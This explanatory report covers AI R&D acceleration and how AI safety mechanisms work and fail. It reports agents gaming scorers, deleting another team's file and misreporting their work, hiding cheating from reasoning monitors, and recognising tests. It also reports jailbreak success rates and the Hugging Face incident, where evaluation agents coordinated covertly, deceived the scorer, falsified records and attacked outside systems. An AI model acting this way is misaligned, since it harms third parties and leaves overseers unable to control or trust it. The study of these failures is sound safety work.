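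The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the trend, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

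Equal multiples of the horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

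The larger limitation is that the tasks differ from real jobs. METR chose most of them so that software could check the answers, and it supplied all the necessary information. Real jobs depend on colleagues, unwritten knowledge and goals that are not fully specified. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, who would be slower than someone familiar with the project. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when software checks the result.

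### Choosing what to work on

An AI system that could only carry out instructions would speed up research, but people would still have to decide what to try. Skill at making those decisions, which researchers call "research taste", is hard to test.

In November, METR tested models on some tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the way developers train models. Rewarding correct answers works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer at once, but it may take a year to find out whether a new research direction was a good idea.

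Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests this kind of judgement more directly. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, a model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with the answers about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested, scored 60%; guessing would score 50%. But because the right answers are human opinions, the benchmark can't show whether a model has better judgement than people. And a model that judges proposals poorly could still be good at choosing experiments with a clear measure of success.

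### AI that speeds up AI research

To improve a model, researchers think of a change, write the code for it, test it, analyse the results and include it in the next large training run if it works. AI agents now do part of this work, and the resulting model can do a larger part of the work on its successor. This feedback could lead to recursive self-improvement.

Benchmarks can't measure how far a company has automated its own AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) therefore proposes other metrics, such as how researchers divide their time and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour.

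According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday by mid-August 2026. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. Each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

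It is easy to read too much into these numbers. Kahn described the first as three days of "research output" per human day, but it counts eight-hour blocks of running time, whether or not they produced anything useful. OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025, which would have raised the number of experiments anyway. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents did, and a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed.

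The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks without payment, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

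Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR's confidence rests partly on that unpublished evidence, not only on the 1.9 figure it was free to publish.

In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2x in an unpublished version of the report and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the unpublished version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's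 early warning threshold. Anthropic has since told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress.

A doubling of the overall rate of progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra (2026), who had not seen the redacted evidence, works this out in stages in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities improve through more compute and through better software, which gets more out of the same compute. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double.

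Better software in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

rate of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments stays the same, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it, Cotra gets a range of four to nine. Since researchers also use up the easiest ideas sooner when they work faster, Cotra settles on roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve. The two figures are surprisingly close, but Cotra says the true one could be substantially higher or lower. People also aren't always good judges of how much a tool helps them.

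### What could slow the feedback

Because of the square root in Cotra's formula, a million digital researchers wouldn't make progress a million times faster. A hundredfold increase in labour alone would speed up software progress tenfold, or less if labour mattered less than Cotra assumes. Agents could write the code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but the company would still need chips to run them and would have to wait for the results.

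The work that people still do is another limit. If agents did nine-tenths of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole process would go ten times as fast, but no faster. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. Checking the agents' work could be one of those tasks, especially if the company wants a person to understand each change before it goes into a new model. A company could speed up the process by reviewing less, but that would make it more dangerous.

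In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), quoted earlier as thezvi, reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks too.

### How soon AI might outdo its makers

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that internal results give him "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at its present speed until recursive self-improvement begins, with AI driving its own development. He expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023. He attributes progress over several years mainly to increasing compute, with researchers discovering new algorithms along the way.

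Pachocki concedes that current training methods improve skills that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because an AI system can be very useful or very dangerous if it surpasses people at enough things, even if it doesn't match them at everything. He also expects that doubts about whether people can monitor the systems will increasingly hold back progress, and he hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily.

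His forecast deserves some weight because he has seen results that outsiders haven't, but this also means they can't examine his evidence. He may be too confident that AI research will be automated, because he leads research at a company that has organised its work around that goal. Still, his forecast is more than a sales pitch, since he also says that no company has solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

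The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", a widely read scenario about runaway AI progress. Early in 2026, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group defines this as AI that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using to write software.

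A later update brought the group's dates slightly closer. Mowshowitz writes that METR's estimate for Anthropic then led many people to expect even faster progress, and that events are now several months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. Acceleration can bring a date much closer. A milestone that is four years away at the old pace is two years away at double the pace, and a year and a half away if the pace doubles again after the first year. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which each speedup produces the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. But the extrapolation depends heavily on what happened at one company over one year. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could have argued that the rate of progress hadn't changed apart from a single jump, but Anthropic's unreleased models make the acceleration clear.

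The best case for slower progress comes from AI companies' own data. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the time horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks with OpenAI and Google data on how agents perform in the companies' real work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The original "AI 2027" scenario is off by a factor of more than 100 for both. These gaps seriously weaken the assumption that a model with a one-week horizon can replace a researcher for a week.

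Whether it is also a reason to expect slow progress depends on whether the gap is growing. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, the same capabilities would reach real work about a year and a half after the benchmarks at METR's current rate. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. That may partly be because researchers give agents messier tasks as they come to trust them, and a few months of data is too little to settle the question.

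OpenAI's schedule falls between the two views. The company says it reached its goal of an "automated research intern" in September, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

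## What safety mechanisms do AI systems have, and how well do they work?

If AI is going to do more of the research that produces its successors, developers need ways to keep it safe. A safety mechanism is a technical measure that makes an AI system less likely to cause harm. Developers use six main kinds: they train a model to behave well, test it for dangerous capabilities, filter what people ask of it, monitor what it does, study its internal workings, and protect it from theft and tampering. All six help, but none is reliable enough to depend on alone.

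### Alignment training

Alignment training is the part of post-training that concerns behaviour more than skill. Developers start by writing down how the model should act, in a document that OpenAI calls a model specification and Anthropic calls a constitution. They put the model in many situations, including some that could prompt misbehaviour, and train it on its graded responses, as in the rest of post-training. Then they look for remaining bad behaviour and train again. If this works, the model refuses to help a would-be terrorist and doesn't deceive the people it works for.

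More than 100 scientists and officials from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), which points out that scientists largely don't know what goals today's models have, if any. Alignment researchers therefore work on behaviour alone, and hope that a model that behaves well in training will do so elsewhere. Even the behaviour they reward may not be what they wanted. For example, a model rewarded for users' approval can learn to flatter them. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests failed to catch a version of GPT-4o so agreeable that it endorsed some users' self-harm.

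The best evidence that alignment training is improving comes from tests of how often agents cheat. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test puts agents from 20 models through 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which they cheat.

"Cheating", which researchers also call "reward hacking", here means taking a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. An agent might tamper with the software that scores it, achieve its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or cross a boundary it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the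 deletion.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

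The individual figures are imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank is uncertain, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

Very capable models appear at both ends of the table, so capability alone doesn't explain cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute found in its own tests that cheating is "substantially shaped" by how developers train a model, including the alignment training, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This is encouraging because developers can change how they train models, but they can also make models behave worse by accident. Faisal reports that Anthropic found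 in August that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

Good behaviour may also break down when agents work in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The share fell to 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different task with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

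Those rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which somewhat encouraged cheating. The comparisons between groups are more informative. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A developer who tests agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often a large team will cheat.

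### Evaluations for dangerous capabilities

Evaluators start with a harm, such as an attack on a company's network, and work out what an attacker would need from a model. They write tasks that require those abilities and try to get the model's best performance by giving it tools, several attempts and good instructions. Sometimes they use a version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. They then compare the results with a threshold above which the developer has usually promised stronger safeguards. These tests protect against a developer unknowingly releasing a dangerous model.

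Evaluations are good at detecting large jumps in capability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared that model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One set of challenges gives a model a security objective without planting a weakness for it to find. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on challenges labelled easy, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group. The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty for a model. On longer attacks, where the model has to plan and recover from failures, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

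It is much harder to show that a model can't do something. One success is enough to establish that a capability is present, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators used the wrong instructions or gave up too early. Rare behaviour is another problem. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of its runs, the chance that evaluators see nothing in n runs is

P(nothing seen) = (1 − p)^n

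Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of behaving harmfully each time it runs. After 1,000 test runs, there is a 90% chance that evaluators have seen nothing wrong. If customers then run the model a million times, they should expect the harmful behaviour about 100 times. These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the tests resemble real use. For example, more test runs will not reveal a capability that appears only when the model has a tool the evaluators never provided.

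Casper and colleagues conclude that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability, and that a model could behave worse than anything evaluators have found. Several developers now say that their tests no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. This doesn't prove that their models could help someone make a weapon, but the developers can no longer use those tests to argue for releasing the models without strong safeguards.

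A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that its evaluations couldn't provide reliable evidence of whether Claude Opus 4.6 was aligned, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Researchers worry that a model might hide a capability by deliberately doing badly, or hide misalignment by behaving well. Evaluators try to make tests more realistic and remove the clues, but they can't be sure they have found every clue. The cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker could also be low because models recognised the tests.

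Even a passing test result can be misleading, because the model may have cheated. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 frontier models 23 hacking tasks and checked every run. Under the normal instructions, models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution, so the rate of honest success was only 26.1%. Strict instructions and a warning that cheaters would fail reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under some of the anti-cheating instructions. A developer that doesn't inspect the runs could therefore overestimate a model's hacking skill and miss its tendency to break rules.

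### Filters against misuse

Alignment training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people can often word a request to get past this training, which is called a "jailbreak". Developers therefore add filters that are separate from the model. One program, usually a smaller AI model, reads the request and estimates how likely it is to be dangerous. Another reads the answer as the main model produces it and can stop it partway. Developers can also review and close accounts that trigger many warnings.

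According to Veiga, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. Safeguards therefore stop some attempts at misuse, but the total number of attempts is unknown because Anthropic can't count those it didn't detect.

Controlled attacks give a better idea of how often safeguards fail. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get help with a biological weapon succeeds 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the figures are 1.4% and 5.7%. These rates are low, but a determined attacker will try more than once, which raises the chance of success.

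In November, Gray Swan held a public competition in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to try to break the safeguards of 26 models. They succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they did so 133 times each on average. If every message had the same chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, and participants sent more than 1,200 each on average. The safeguards therefore seem to stop most amateurs, but far fewer of the skilled, persistent people who worry developers most.

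The safeguards have nevertheless improved. Casper and colleagues report that developers have made them much harder to break, though experts still can. In an earlier competition, participants carried out more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems.

Stricter filters would catch more attacks but also block more legitimate users. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, a billion conversations will include 1,000 dangerous ones. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would catch 950 and miss 50. It would also flag about a million harmless conversations, many of them from biologists and security engineers whose work resembles an attack. No company has enough staff to review every flagged conversation carefully, and customers who keep getting blocked may go to a competitor.

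### Monitoring behaviour and written reasoning

Filters mainly deal with dangerous users, while monitoring is meant to catch an agent that does something its user didn't want. Software records every action the agent takes and the reasoning it writes as it works. A second AI model reads the record and flags anything suspicious. A person can then investigate, or the system can stop the agent before it carries out a risky command.

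Current models work through hard problems in text before they act, and the text often shows what they are trying to do. In a 2025 case that Casper and colleagues cite, a model wrote "let's hack" before finding a way to pass programming tests without solving the problems.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, applied this to 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it seriously evaded monitoring, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved a change. One agent announced that it had converted a set of software tests, but its reasoning revealed that it had deleted a failing one, which its summary to the user did not mention.

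Even a 2% rate matters when some companies run thousands of sessions a day. The agents in these cases were also doing routine work. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

Monitors also miss things. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked its automated monitor against cases of cheating that people had found by hand, but warns that it may still miss some, so the monitor's counts are minimums. Asking the agents is a poor substitute. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in AISI's tests cheated and, when asked afterwards, described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

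The greatest weakness of monitoring a model's written reasoning is that the reasoning may not match what the model is doing. In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating. The model learned to leave its plans to cheat out of the text, but often went on cheating. Developers can therefore use written reasoning to detect bad behaviour, but training the model against what they find could make its reasoning unreliable as evidence. Future models might also do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read.

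Developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI, because agents produce far more text than people could read. Casper and colleagues warn that people may struggle to understand or verify such a system.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal workings directly. If they could do this reliably, they might detect deception in a model that behaved perfectly and wrote nothing suspicious.

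A neural network contains layers of small units called neurons. As the model processes a piece of text, each neuron computes a number, its activation, which depends on the text. The neuron then adds

contribution = a × w

to a running result that later layers use. Here a is the activation and w is a list of numbers that stays the same whatever the text. If each neuron had one recognisable job, researchers could label the neurons and follow the model's computation.

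For years, most researchers thought it was hopeless to try to understand a network by studying its individual neurons. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the individual neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". The standard explanation was "superposition", in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that network instead. But the second network only approximates the first, and safety researchers can't assume that what it leaves out is harmless.

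In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata blames much of the confusion in the old image model on its design and on weak research tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to understand, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

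Anthropic's own researchers then found something similar. Earlier work had mostly studied what makes a neuron active, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what it contributes. They showed that a neuron active on seemingly unrelated topics can contribute the same concept to both. For example, one neuron in an open model from Meta is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the Gospels. In both cases it contributes "John", the name shared by the program, John the Ripper, and the Gospel's author. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

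*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that researchers can trace a model's computations using about as few neurons as autoencoder features. Together these results are progress because they let researchers study a model without first building an imperfect copy of it.

The findings also have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text, steer a model's behaviour and help an auditor find behaviours that they had hidden in models through extra training. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than filters trained for the purpose.

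How far this extends to the largest models is disputed. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the relevant parts of one model raised its prediction error by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in error. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in one family, which supports Cammarata's view. But the number needed for each piece of text rose about twentyfold, so people would have many more neurons to interpret.

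The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether interpretability methods work on their private models. Researchers also label neurons using text they have already examined, but the behaviour that matters most for safety may appear only in situations nobody has examined. Deception probably involves thousands of neurons that look harmless individually, so researchers would have to recognise it from how those neurons work together.

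### Security of the model itself

A finished model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's filters and monitors, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, so theft would undo most of the developer's protections.

Developers protect a model's weights by limiting which people and machines can access them, encrypting them, logging every access and restricting how much data can leave their systems. They also run agents in "sandboxes", closed environments meant to stop an agent from reaching other systems. OpenAI's agents did reach other systems in July, when they attacked Hugging Face. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer to steal its weights, and a developer has to defend against all of them.

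Security can't help when a developer chooses to publish a model's weights, as many do. These open-weight models allow outsiders to do safety research and make people less dependent on a few companies, but nobody can recall them. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. If that gap persists, keeping a dangerous capability secure in a closed model may give the world only about a year to prepare.

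Since users can remove the filters from an open model, researchers try to make the model itself harder to misuse. One approach, "unlearning", aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model through further training. It has worked poorly so far, and even the best methods have withstood only a few hundred steps of retraining meant to restore the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

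Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better than applying safeguards after training. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. Casper and colleagues report that the resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as models protected by methods applied after training. Filtering the data is the most promising protection for open models, but nobody knows how many other dangerous capabilities it would work for. A model can be useful without learning about dangerous viruses, but it is harder to see how it could write good software without learning things that help it attack software.

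### Combining imperfect protections

Because every mechanism fails sometimes, developers use several at once, which engineers call "defence in depth". Suppose that a dangerous action has to get past three checks, each of which misses one case in ten. If the checks fail independently, all three will miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one case in a thousand. This would be an excellent result from three mediocre checks.

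Now suppose that they share a flaw that defeats all three in 5% of cases, and that in the remaining 95% they still fail independently one time in ten. The chance that all three miss is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

which is about one in twenty, or fifty times worse. Adding a fourth check with the same flaw barely changes this, but halving the shared flaw almost halves the failures.

A developer could easily overlook this problem, because only a test of the whole system would reveal it. Suppose each of the three checks misses one case in ten, and half of those misses come from the shared flaw. Testing each check separately would still show a 10% miss rate, but all three together would miss about one case in twenty.

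AI safety mechanisms may share flaws for several reasons. If a developer builds both the agent and its monitor from the same model, the monitor may have the agent's blind spots. An agent that can tell when it is being watched might behave well both in evaluations and in front of the monitor. Vaid's experiments suggest that agents checking one another's work might pick up the faults they are supposed to catch. Mechanisms therefore add the most protection when they fail for different reasons. Security around a model's weights, for instance, doesn't depend on whether the model is honest.

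### What the Singapore Consensus lists as unsolved

Scientists from American and Chinese companies, universities and government institutes contributed to the Singapore Consensus, so its list of open problems reflects a range of views. Much of the list concerns measurement. Researchers need evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and a way to estimate with high confidence the worst it could do. They also need clear limits on the abilities that would help a system escape control. According to the Consensus, assessing this risk still relies more on prediction than on experiment.

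Other problems concern building the systems. Nobody has a fully satisfactory way to specify what people want, especially when they disagree or change their minds. Nobody can yet build safeguards that resist determined attackers or make an open model permanently forget something dangerous. Developers don't yet train agents to deal safely with other agents that have different or hostile aims, although researchers have made progress on this in simpler systems.

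The most ambitious goal is a numerical safety guarantee. Engineers can put a limit on how often a jet engine or a nuclear reactor is likely to fail. Researchers would like to do the same for AI by proving that a system, or at least the software that contains it, has certain properties. The contributors say that current methods can't provide strong assurances about how a frontier model will behave.

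The contributors believe that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods they already had, such as better testing and monitoring. They want research into why developers fail to use these methods, and they argue that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to adopt them.

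## Is safety falling behind?

New capabilities have repeatedly arrived before the safeguards they needed, and in 2026 this delay allowed AI agents to break into real companies. Such delays don't necessarily mean that people are less protected than they used to be. A developer can respond late and still keep the danger small, and a prompt response doesn't help if the safeguard doesn't work.

### Timing and adequacy

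Safety can fall behind in timing, meaning that capabilities arrive faster than responses to them. It can also fall behind in adequacy, meaning that the shortfall in protection grows. Sienicki and Sienicki explain why evidence of late responses doesn't prove a growing shortfall. Their capability–control gap, G, widens whenever capability grows faster than control:

if dC_AI/dt > dC_control/dt, then dG/dt > 0

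Saying that safety is falling behind compares rates of progress, but protection depends on whether there is enough safety at a given time. Suppose a river rises by 10 centimetres a year and a town raises its flood wall by only 5. The town is falling behind, but if the wall starts 3 metres above the water, the town will stay dry for 60 years. Another town raises its wall as fast as the river rises but still floods every spring, because the wall has always been a metre too low. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that in AI, a gap that isn't changing may already be unsafe.

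To judge timing, we can compare the date when a capability appeared with the date when a suitable safeguard was in use. Adequacy is harder to judge because it depends on how much harm to expect. For AI agents, a rough estimate for any month would be

expected harm = runs × misbehaviour rate × share not stopped × damage per case

where a run is one attempt at a task by one agent. If developers cut the misbehaviour rate from 4% to 1% while the number of runs grows tenfold, agents will misbehave 2.5 times as often as before. More capable agents may also do more damage each time. Better-behaved models are therefore compatible with rising danger, though better monitoring could offset the increase.

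### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but those using an unreleased research model did most of what followed.

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

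Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness did not provide a way in. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. But the agents rarely gave up, and many that were stuck began looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had intended to keep them isolated from one another, but they shared a service for installing software, and one agent worked out how to leave messages there. Another agent that came across the messages wrote, "We've found other agents!" About 1,200 agents used the service as a message board over the next five days.

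Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the benchmark's published description and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they set out to deceive it. Some tried to replace the target software with an easier version, and others tried to alter the records of their own work. One agent became the main coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

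The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. By the following afternoon, about 700 agents had joined an attack on the company. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on a search for solutions to the tasks. In either case, the agents were trying to pass a test, and the attack couldn't have helped them because OpenAI had never implemented the check that worried them. The flags they already had would have been enough.

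Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and risky, but carried on. Another stopped because it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then resumed when a fellow agent posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

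The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also broke into a customer's application at Modal, another cloud company. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), the incident involved four accounts on four services. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

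Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an intrusion and suspected an AI agent, but did not learn until the following week that the agent was OpenAI's. OpenAI's security software raised an alert on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters OpenAI didn't notice until after someone had notified the FBI. Activity on the message board had already fallen after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR doesn't know why so many ended at once, but OpenAI can't have ended them in response to an attack it hadn't yet discovered.

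METR's account has limits. Three people had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove confidential information, although METR says it noted any important removals in the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. It also admits that it made some edits partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

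### Why the safeguards failed

OpenAI already had much of the protection it needed. Its public models come with standing instructions, filters and an automatic reviewer of risky actions, but it used none of these in this evaluation. In a test after the incident, restoring ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make the research model's agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise other systems.

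OpenAI also monitored the written reasoning of agents in many of its training runs, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI had checked the closed test environment, but the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about.

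People missed warnings too. An agent left the first note for others during a training run on 12 May, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw both behaviours in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. In early July the agents' traffic crashed the software service. Security staff happened to erase the board when they rebuilt the service, and OpenAI restarted the evaluations. Agents were running a new board by 8 July. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an alert in June had not stopped the evaluation, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment.

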